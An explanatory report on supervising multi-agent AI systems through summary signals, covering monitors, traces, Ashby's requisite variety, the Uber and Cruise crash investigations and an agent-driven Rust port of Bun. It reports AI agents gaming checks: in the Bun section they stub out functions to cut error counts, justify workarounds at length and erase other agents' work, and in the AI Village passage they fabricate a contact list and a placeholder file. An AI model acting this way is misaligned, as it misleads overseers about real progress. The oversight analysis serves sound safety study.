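# Overseeing AI systems made of many parts through summary signals

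## What summary signals are and why supervisors depend on them

A summary signal is something that people or programs compute from a system's activity and that someone reads instead of the activity itself, which is much larger. Examples include a pass or fail on a test, a monthly count of crashes, an alarm on a server, and a language model's one-paragraph summary of a day of work by other language models.

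Such signals matter for AI because many AI systems now consist of several modules, each with its own inputs, outputs and task. Often a module is an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search, reads the result and repeats until it finishes or someone stops it. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides a task among the agents and combines their results. The system's supervisors, who may be developers, operators or regulators, can't read all this activity, so they watch the signals. When a signal looks wrong, they intervene by correcting an agent, pausing it, undoing its work or shutting the system down.

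### One run and its trace

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, illustrates the problem with a contractor who asks a company's all-purpose assistant to book a trip to Sydney for a conference next week, with two nights at a hotel near the venue. The assistant forwards the request in plain text to a booking agent. The text omits the departure airport and the class of travel, so the booking agent fills in the usual values, which are for an executive leaving from head office. The contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

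Suppose the assistant is an orchestrator directing three agents, one each for search, booking and budget. The trace, the full record of the run, might look like this (the timings and the two extra agents are invented).

| Step | Module | Event | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Receives the contractor's message | 0 |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Asks the search agent for the dates and the venue | 2 |
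| 3 | Search agent | Runs a web search and returns both | 9 |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Sends the booking agent a plain-text request, with no departure airport or cabin class | 12 |
| 5 | Booking agent | Writes in its reasoning that the traveller is an executive at head office | 15 |
| 6 | Booking agent | Calls the airline and hotel tools and receives two confirmations | 31 |
| 7 | Booking agent | Returns the confirmations, the price and the label "executive" | 33 |
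| 8 | Orchestrator | Sends the price and the label to the budget agent | 34 |
| 9 | Budget agent | Compares the price with the limit for executives and approves it | 37 |
| 10 | Orchestrator | Confirms the trip to the contractor | 40 |

The lines that belong to one agent form its transcript. A real trace holds much more per line. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, sorts the contents into five groups: the agents' state and identity, the inputs and results of each operation, runtime figures such as time and cost, reasoning where the model exposes it, and the permissions behind each action. Logging tools differ in how many of these they capture. A tool that skips reasoning would omit step 5, and no analysis of the log could then recover why the ticket was wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient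 evidence. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend recording what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself.

### Five kinds of signal

Mathematically, a summary signal is a function *s* from the set of possible traces to a smaller set of values. Many traces therefore share a value, and a supervisor who reads only the value cannot tell them apart. A miss occurs when a trace with a real problem gets a value that means "no problem", and a false alarm occurs when a harmless trace gets a value that means "look here". If a language model computes the signal, the same trace may get different values on different days, which adds noise but doesn't change the rest of the argument.

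An outcome signal uses only the result. In the travel run, the result is the pair of confirmations, so the signal's value is "success". Operational signals measure what the run consumed and whether anything broke. The travel run took 40 seconds, made three tool calls and had no errors. A structural signal records who contacted whom, how often and in what order, but not the content of the messages. In the travel run, the structure is a star, in which the orchestrator and its three agents exchanged six messages and the agents exchanged none with each other.

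The remaining kinds of signal depend on the content. A written summary might read "Return flights and two nights near the venue, within budget", and every phrase would be true. A monitor (a program or model that reads activity and returns a verdict) would probably not raise its score, since nobody broke a rule.

So all five signals look healthy even though the contractor has the wrong ticket. The structural signal comes closest to revealing the mistake, because it shows that the booking agent never sent back a question. But a correct booking for a real executive would produce the same star.

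### Why nobody can read everything

A supervisor could read a ten-line trace in full. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, grants that close supervision of a single agent may be feasible but denies that it is for hundreds. If every agent wrote only as fast as one person reads, reading everything would take as many readers as there are agents. The supervisor's job then becomes deciding where to direct limited attention.

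The number of pairs of agents that could interact grows faster than the number of agents. A system of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 agents make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 1,000 make 499,500. A thousand agents is a realistic number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 running in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

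The formula gives the number of possible links, and a strict star uses far fewer. But Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can edit, so two agents may influence each other without exchanging a message. The number of possible conditions of the whole system grows even faster. If each agent can be in ten distinguishable conditions, five agents have 100,000 joint conditions and ten have ten billion. Because of chance, two runs from an identical start can also end differently, so testers have to repeat each run.

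Even with enough readers to handle the volume, supervisors would still face what Reid and colleagues call oversight illegibility. By this they mean that the planning and exchanges behind a decision are spread across several agents' contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain and a reviewer struggles to assemble it, even when every line is readable. The travel run is a small example. The orchestrator's transcript contains an accurate account of the contractor's request, the booking agent's contains a guess that is right for most travellers, and the budget agent's contains a correct comparison of a price with a limit. Three reviewers who each read one transcript could approve all three. To find the mistake, one person has to consider steps 1, 4 and 5 together and know that this traveller is a contractor.

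Foster describes the same pattern in general terms, saying that a failure may arise from a series of decisions that were each reasonable locally. He adds that the events form a partial order, in which some steps depend on others and some run in parallel, so a reader cannot simply read them from top to bottom. The text also may not show what drove an action, because a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, can differ from the strategy it then follows. Reid and colleagues still rank chain of thought among the best tools for understanding a decision.

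### What averages and alarms lose

The usual way to summarize many agents in one number is to average their results, but very different systems can have the same average. For example, two systems might each have ten agents that share the work equally. In the first, every agent errs on 2% of its tasks. In the second, nine agents never err and one errs on 20%. Both systems have an overall error rate of 2%. Replacing one agent could remove every error in the second system, but the supervisor couldn't tell that from the average.

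Counting error-free runs hardly helps distinguish the even system from the lopsided one. If each run passes through all ten agents and their errors are independent, the even system completes 81.7% of runs without an error (0.98 to the tenth power) and the lopsided one completes 80%.

With enough data, splitting the error count by agent distinguishes the two systems. After 100 tasks per agent, the lopsided system has about 20 errors, all from one agent, while the even system has about two from each. After ten tasks per agent, the supervisor could easily go wrong, because the bad agent has an 11% chance of making no errors and an agent with a 2% error rate has an 18% chance of making at least one. A finer signal gives the supervisor more numbers to read, each based on fewer observations.

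Agreement among agents is another tempting summary signal. When nine out of ten agents give the same answer, their agreement is reassuring only if their errors are independent. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models with similar training tend to have similar blind spots, and strong agreement can reflect only those.

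Rare problems cause trouble of another sort. Suppose a system completes 10,000 runs, of which 10 are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad runs while raising a false alarm on 1% of good ones. It flags 9 of the 10 bad runs. It also flags 1% of 9,990 good runs, which is about 100. Of some 109 flags, then, only 9 point to a real problem, or one in twelve. In general, if a share *p* of runs is bad, the monitor catches a share *c* of them and falsely flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

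*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on *f*. Catching all ten bad runs would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Overall accuracy is a useless guide here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9% of runs.

The monitor is still well worth having because it reduces the number of runs to review from 10,000 to 109. A second monitor with the same error rates, reading only the flagged runs, would leave about 8 true flags and 1 false one, but would miss roughly one more bad run. This calculation again assumes independent errors. Two monitors that run on the same underlying model may well flag the same harmless runs, in which case the second would remove far fewer of them.

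### How small a signal can be

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby proved a general limit on supervision through a small signal. Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He called the limit the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct states something can take.

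Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table. A player D picks a row, which represents a disturbance. A second player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, which represents a response. The cell where they meet is the outcome, which R tries to hold to a target. Ashby assumes that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so R needs a different response to each disturbance to keep the outcome the same. If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

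R can keep one outcome steady over at most *c* rows, because each row needs a new column. At the next row R must reuse a column, and the condition guarantees that this column will give a different outcome there. With variety on a logarithmic scale, the law is that the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

Suppose the regulator is a supervisor who knows the system only through a light that is green, amber or red. Twelve faults are possible, and they need different answers in Ashby's sense, meaning that no single response gives the same outcome for two of them. With three colours, the supervisor can have at most three standing responses. Some colour must cover at least four faults, and the single response to that colour turns those four faults into four different outcomes, so at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes remain whatever the supervisor does.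 If only one outcome is acceptable, at most three of the twelve faults can end well, because each response produces that outcome for at most one fault.

Ashby stresses that the law concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment, so no new device can overturn it. Supervisors who watch the same three colours therefore face the same lower limit on the variety of outcomes, however clever they are.

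The law also applies to what the supervisor sends back to the system. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten opposing divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the divisions' ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, he could not fully counter the divisions, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

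Outcome signals have an extra weakness in this theory. According to *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a regulator that learns of a disturbance only through its effect on the outcome can never be perfect, because the better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it gets about the disturbance. Such a regulator can work well where harm comes in degrees and a small error warns of a large one, but it is poorly suited to cases where the first visible error is already the accident.

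The main reply is that real systems seldom meet the condition. Many faults have the same cure, and a supervisor need only distinguish states that call for different responses. Ashby allowed for this: if each outcome occurs *k* times in its column, the floor drops from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). With twelve faults, three responses and *k* = 4, the floor drops from four to one, and full control becomes possible. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, makes a similar correction for buffering, the absorption of disturbances before anybody has to respond. A spending cap on an agent is a buffer in this sense. Foster favours such devices for agents, including sandboxes and permission systems, because they block unsafe actions regardless of the model's output.

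The travel run supports the reply. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing the plain-text request with a form that has fields for the departure airport and cabin class. When the booking agent receives the form with those fields empty, it stops and asks. Checking whether any field is empty gives a signal with only two possible values, but it catches a mistake that five larger signals missed. A signal's usefulness depends on which situations it distinguishes. A light for low, medium and high cost has more values, but it would not have helped the contractor.

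Dividing a system's states well among a signal's values requires knowing beforehand which states call for which response. This is hard with an agent, which works out its course of action during the run, so its designers cannot examine that course in advance. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never leave the trial stage because a risk assessor has to approve a list of possible activities that nobody can complete. A very small signal may be enough for a foreseen fault, but an unforeseen fault has no signal value assigned to it and falls under whichever value it resembles, which may be the one for "all well". A supervisor willing to shut the system down on any suspicion needs to know much less, since shutdown deals with many faults at once, but it also halts all the good work in progress.

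### Checking the parts separately

So far, this report has treated the system as a single unit. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and a pioneer of AI research, studied when an observer can analyze the parts of a complex system separately. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak, though not zero, between them. Engineers call the strength of these interactions coupling.

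His example is a building with thick outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has its own temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, and after some days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one. Once the cubicles within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

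That thermometer gives a summary signal that loses almost no information, because heat flows quickly inside a room and evens out the differences that an average would hide. No such process evens out the error rates of ten agents, so their average could be misleading. Before trusting one number for a group, a supervisor needs a reason to think that its members are alike.

When coupling is weak, a supervisor has far fewer relations to consider. If 1,000 agents are divided into 100 groups of ten, there are 4,500 pairs of agents within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups. The supervisor therefore has 9,450 relations to consider instead of the 499,500 pairs among all the agents. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, which takes an average of fifty billion billion blind attempts to open. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can solve the dials one by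 one in about 500 attempts. The click is a signal from a single module, and it helps because no dial's correct setting depends on any other dial.

Sources disagree about how often real systems are nearly decomposable. Simon accepted that few conceivable systems are, but held that many natural ones are. An introduction to a reprint of his essay, *The architecture of complexity*, points to connections that cut across the hierarchy and says Simon hoped these matter less. A blog post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), goes further, calling his view of social systems significantly incomplete compared with the later theory of complex adaptive systems, which studies patterns that arise as many parts adjust to one another.

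There is evidence for both views among AI agents. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, except in programming. More typically, one module sent a query and its complete context to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time. A supervisor can check most of such a system piece by piece. Forms with fixed fields also make this kind of checking easier, since they limit what one agent can pass to the next.

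The AI Village, a public experiment run by the project AI Digest, is a counterexample. In it, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Checking the agents one at a time would have shown each of them searching diligently for a document with a name and a location. The fault lay in the shared folder, and Reid and colleagues suggest a small remedy: a tag on each file that records which agent created it and on what evidence.

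## Driverless cars: disengagement counts and a failure between modules

Engineers of driverless cars encountered this kind of failure years before anyone connected language-model agents. A car's driving software is a chain of modules, and each module treats the previous one's output as fact, much as the agents treated the empty file. For more than a decade, California supervised tests of these cars partly through a yearly count of the times automated driving stopped.

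### The driving stack and the yearly count

The classic driverless car design, which engineers call a stack, has five stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Tracking links the detections of one object over time, which gives its speed and heading. Prediction uses the label and the track to estimate where the object will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that avoid those places, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. If perception labels a cyclist as a parked car, the planner may pass too close even though its code contains no error.

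During most road tests a trained driver sits at the wheel. A disengagement occurs when this driver takes over or the system hands back control. From 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements and mileage every year. Cars with these permits covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate that can be used to rank companies, though the ranking may mislead.

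Suppose firm A tests on wide suburban roads, where a car meets one hard situation every 100 miles, such as a person stepping out from behind a double-parked van. A's software needs a human to take over in one hard situation out of 100. Firm B tests in a dense city, where a car meets 40 hard situations every 100 miles, and its software needs a human to take over in one out of 400. After 100,000 miles, A has met 1,000 hard situations and reports 10 disengagements, while B has met 40,000 and reports 100. A looks ten times safer, although B's software needs a human a quarter as often in hard situations. If the firms swapped roads, A would report 400 disengagements and B two or three.

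The disengagement rate is *h* × *q*, where *h* is the number of hard situations per mile and *q* is the share of them that the software cannot handle. A reader cannot work out *q* from the rate alone. The companies' reports described the location and circumstances of each disengagement, so a patient reader could partly adjust for *h*, but nobody reported how many hard situations the software had handled well.

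The rate also depends on the driver. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even with the same software on the same roads, and a driver who has stopped watching will report none. The reports also left out simulation, private roads and tests in other states. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows service beyond testing, so a company's best-developed cars could drop out of the count.

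The California DMV responded to the ranking problem by saying that it had never meant the reports for comparing companies, only for insight into what each permit holder was doing. Companies objected to the burden of reporting routine events that had nothing to do with safety. The DMV largely agreed in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, writing that disengagement reports had covered any deactivation, including precautionary ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

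That verdict is a little too harsh, because a falling rate is fair evidence of better software when one company drives fixed routes and keeps its instructions to drivers the same. But companies change the routes and the instructions as the software improves. A precautionary takeover may also be the only record of a near miss, so a regulator that stops collecting reports of these takeovers needs another way to learn of near misses.

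### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a modified Volvo SUV at night in Tempe, Arizona, when the car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman.

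| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | System or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar makes the first detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | Lidar reports a new, unknown object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No change of plan |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No change of plan |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | No change of plan for the object |
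| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No change of plan |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No change of plan |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

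Two design rules produced this sequence. First, the software assigned each object a goal based on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Second, the software erased an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Prediction then restarted from a single position, which was not enough to calculate any movement.

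The sensors therefore located the woman repeatedly for 4.4 seconds, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. When her label changed, the software treated her as a stationary object in another lane, and when the label held for a moment, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle moving parallel to the car, so in neither case was she in the car's predicted path. Labelling her a pedestrian would not have led it to predict the crossing at once, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian.

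The planner found a path around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system classified it as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, the system had reclassified it as a bicycle in the car's own lane, and that path was no longer available.

Uber had programmed the software to hold back the brakes for one second in such emergencies while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company added this pause because the alarm might be false, and braking violently for a hazard that isn't there is dangerous. Real emergencies are rare, so most alarms could well be false, as in the earlier example of 10,000 runs. If a crash was unavoidable after the pause, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

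Under Uber's limits on automatic braking, the pause made the impact harder, but the crash had already become unavoidable while the software kept changing its labels. The limits capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and its build-up at 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking would therefore have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking that began to build at once would have cut the car's speed by roughly 3.6 metres per second (half of 5 × 1.2²), or 8 mph, by the moment of impact. The car actually lost about 4 mph, because it was already slowing for a turn.

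### The operator and the missing handovers

The operator was the last safeguard. Six seconds before impact, she looked down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and kept looking there for five seconds. Over the trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking there, while her phone account streamed a television show. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

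The investigators used "complacency" to mean the well-documented effect that people watch an automated system less closely when it seldom fails. The EU's AI Act also calls for overseers to guard against this effect. More reliable software can therefore make the human backup less attentive. Uber had weakened this backup further in autumn 2017, when it cut the crew of each test car from two to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made this task simpler, but the person who was supposed to be watching the road now had to do it.

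Blaming the operator is reasonable but incomplete. If she had looked up in time, the software would still have had the same fault when the next person crossed the road. An investigator has to look at what passed between the modules to find that fault. The classifier revised its label when the data changed, as it should. The predictor had one position and the label "other", so predicting a stationary object was defensible. The planner avoided everything that the predictor placed in its path. But the system had measured the woman's movement over the previous seconds and then discarded it at the boundary between labelling and prediction. Simon's near-decomposability did not hold here, because the quality of every prediction depended on whether another module's labels stayed the same.

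There was a similar gap between the software and the operator. The design relied on her during the one-second pause but gave her no sign that the pause had begun, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

There was another gap between Uber's software and Volvo's. The SUV's factory system could warn of pedestrians and brake for them, but Uber's test mode switched it off. The two companies gave understandable reasons for this. The radars shared frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing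 a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Some faults lay within a single module. The perception module never labelled the woman correctly, and the prediction module did not allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. After the crash, Uber added mid-block crossing to the goals the software could predict for pedestrians, kept an object's history when its label changed, removed the pause and left Volvo's system on. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber's engineers already knew which accident they had to prevent, which weakens this evidence. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

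### What a count would have recorded

The trip contained two disengagements. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took over, recorded the event and switched automation back on within about 13 seconds. The second disengagement came when she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A disengagement count gives both events the same weight. The count would still have been two if she had looked up a few seconds earlier and braked, saving a life.

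California would not have received even this number, because its count excluded tests in other states. The car's diagnostics did not help either. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and all the modules were running as Uber had designed them.

The company's records of results also gave little warning. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. The NTSB found 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. The count alone doesn't show whether the other drivers were at fault in the rear-end collisions or the test cars had braked in ways that people behind did not expect.

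More useful signals were available inside the car. One was how often the software changed its label for a single object, which it did at least six times in this case. Such changes may be common for distant objects at night, so engineers would have needed to learn how many were normal before setting an alarm. Another signal was the operator's gaze. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 its reviews of the footage identified 18 people who had broken the phone policy. But supervisors did not check the footage often, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

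### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise crash exposed a different weakness because the regulator relied on the company to find out what had happened. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. As in Tempe, a later module responded correctly to the wrong label. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so the car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

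Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and showed video. The DMV later said the video it saw had ended with the first stop, Cruise had not mentioned the second movement, and the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording to officials, that poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings, and that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it.

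Even on the account more favorable to Cruise, the regulator's knowledge of the dragging, the most serious part of the event, depended on a video link and on what the company's staff chose to say. Cruise's early written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also omitted the dragging. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and, in a separate settlement with prosecutors, admitted filing a false report. A count of crashes would have been correct throughout, since there was one crash on either account.

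### What companies must report now

California has replaced the disengagement report. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the change on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others in stages. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking, miles travelled, a wider range of collisions, and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck. Police can also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule.

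The Tempe crash is a useful test of these signals. A system failure counts only if a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the software from driving reliably. Uber's software was following its design, so a company could argue that there was no malfunction to report. The version of the hard-braking signal that the California DMV proposed in February 2026 covers test cars that lose at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. Uber's car never braked that hard before the impact.

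Unlike the old count, the hard-braking signal comes from the car's motion and doesn't depend on a driver's decision to intervene. It should catch many near misses. But a company can lower its hard-braking figure either by making its cars drive more carefully or by suppressing braking, as Uber did for other reasons. Regulators would need to compare the figure with collision reports to tell which had happened.

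Mileage data make it possible to calculate rates, but these still depend on how difficult the roads are. Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy ordinary-sized cars. Uber's fleet had covered far more than that on the Tempe route without exposing the fault. The same rules require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The California DMV asks companies to describe how the evidence supports this argument, but doesn't require all of the evidence, which it says may be "highly technical and voluminous". The regulator therefore again reads a summary written by the company, though it can now demand specific information about incidents.

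The DMV also has more possible responses than before, or more columns to choose from in Ashby's terms. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather, so when it gets a warning about night driving, for example, it no longer has to choose between doing nothing and suspending the permit.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which has been in effect since June 2025 and covers both automated driving systems and driver assistance that needs constant human attention. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash if automation was engaged within the 30 seconds before it and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems,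 the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies report certain less serious crashes monthly. Because of the 30-second window, a last-moment takeover like the one in Tempe does not exempt a crash from reporting.

NHTSA calls the order "an early-warning mechanism". It can reveal a defect before many more crashes happen, but only after the first one. In 2026 the agency declined to require reports of near misses, because they would add to a reporting burden that it already put at 19,208 hours a year for the industry. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It has also withdrawn a proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

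The federal crash counts can't be converted into crash rates, because companies need not disclose their mileage or fleet size. NHTSA also warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more. The advocacy group Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the 2025 version of the order did little about underreporting.

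The Cruise problem also persists in part. NHTSA publishes most of each report as the company wrote it. The company must update its report when it receives new information, but the order doesn't require it to look for any. The fields NHTSA lists for its public files cover things like the vehicle, the road and the object struck, so a fault between modules could appear only in the narrative, which a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

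The modules have become harder to separate. In 2024 Tesla began replacing much of the hand-written code in its driver-assistance software with a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, said in late 2025 that it trains its main components together, but that they still produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads that other software can check. Training the stages together may remove boundaries like the one at which Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history. But in a system without explicit intermediate outputs, an investigator would have no list of changing labels to build a table from, as was possible for Tempe.

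## Software written by many agents and judged by its tests

Code that agents write is easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network because programmers can read it. But agents now write code much faster than people read it, so developers judge a lot of it by its tests. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The passes and failures of a collection of tests, or test suite, form an outcome signal.

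### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running and building programs in JavaScript, the web's main programming language. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in a year, in the language Zig. Zig programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Bun crashed or leaked memory where its code released memory twice, too early or never. In another language, Rust, the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects many such mistakes.

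In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes using agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year, and that the agents cost $165,000. Sumner has a stake in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on an early version of its model Claude Fable 5.

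Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then drew up a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

He divided the work among about 50 workflows, each looping over a list of tasks such as files to translate or errors to fix. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and another applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, with 16 agents each. The reviewing agents saw only the changed lines, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious faults, including one in code that had compiled without errors. The code set a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used memory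 that had already been freed.

Sumner followed progress through compiler errors, test results and the reviewing agents' findings. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which a workflow sorted by package and handed out as a to-do list. Once the code compiled, the tests served this purpose. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could check both the old version and the new one. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

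When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions in the workflow and left the code to the agents. Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared one copy of the project began using version-control commands that set aside or erased each other's unsaved work. He banned those commands and split the agents among four copies.

Later, Sumner asked the agents to get every package to compile, and they began replacing faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the job. Stubs lower the error count just as real repairs do, so the count alone can't distinguish between them. Sumner, who monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, also noticed suspiciously long comments defending workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and says both habits stopped within hours.

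Before he made the port the main version of Bun, he checked that the test system was really running the tests, and he read much of the old and new code side by side.

### Defects that got through

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. His team had fixed them all. He describes four in detail.

| Code | Old version | Port | Where the fault appeared |
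|---|---|---|---|
| A check that also updated a list of files | Always ran the update | Dropped the check, and the update with it, from release builds | Live reloading in some web projects |
| Conversion of a two-byte text format | Ignored an odd byte at the end | Crashed | Text with an odd number of bytes |
| Store of long file names | Held 8.4 million | Held 270,272 | Large projects |
| Colour markers in printed text | Processed before the program filled in names | Processed afterwards, names included | "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

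Most of the 19 came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently, so a reviewer comparing the two texts would have trouble catching them. The file-name store, however, failed because an agent had given it a temporary size, with a comment that a later phase of the work should set the real one, and no later phase did. The smaller store then exposed a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

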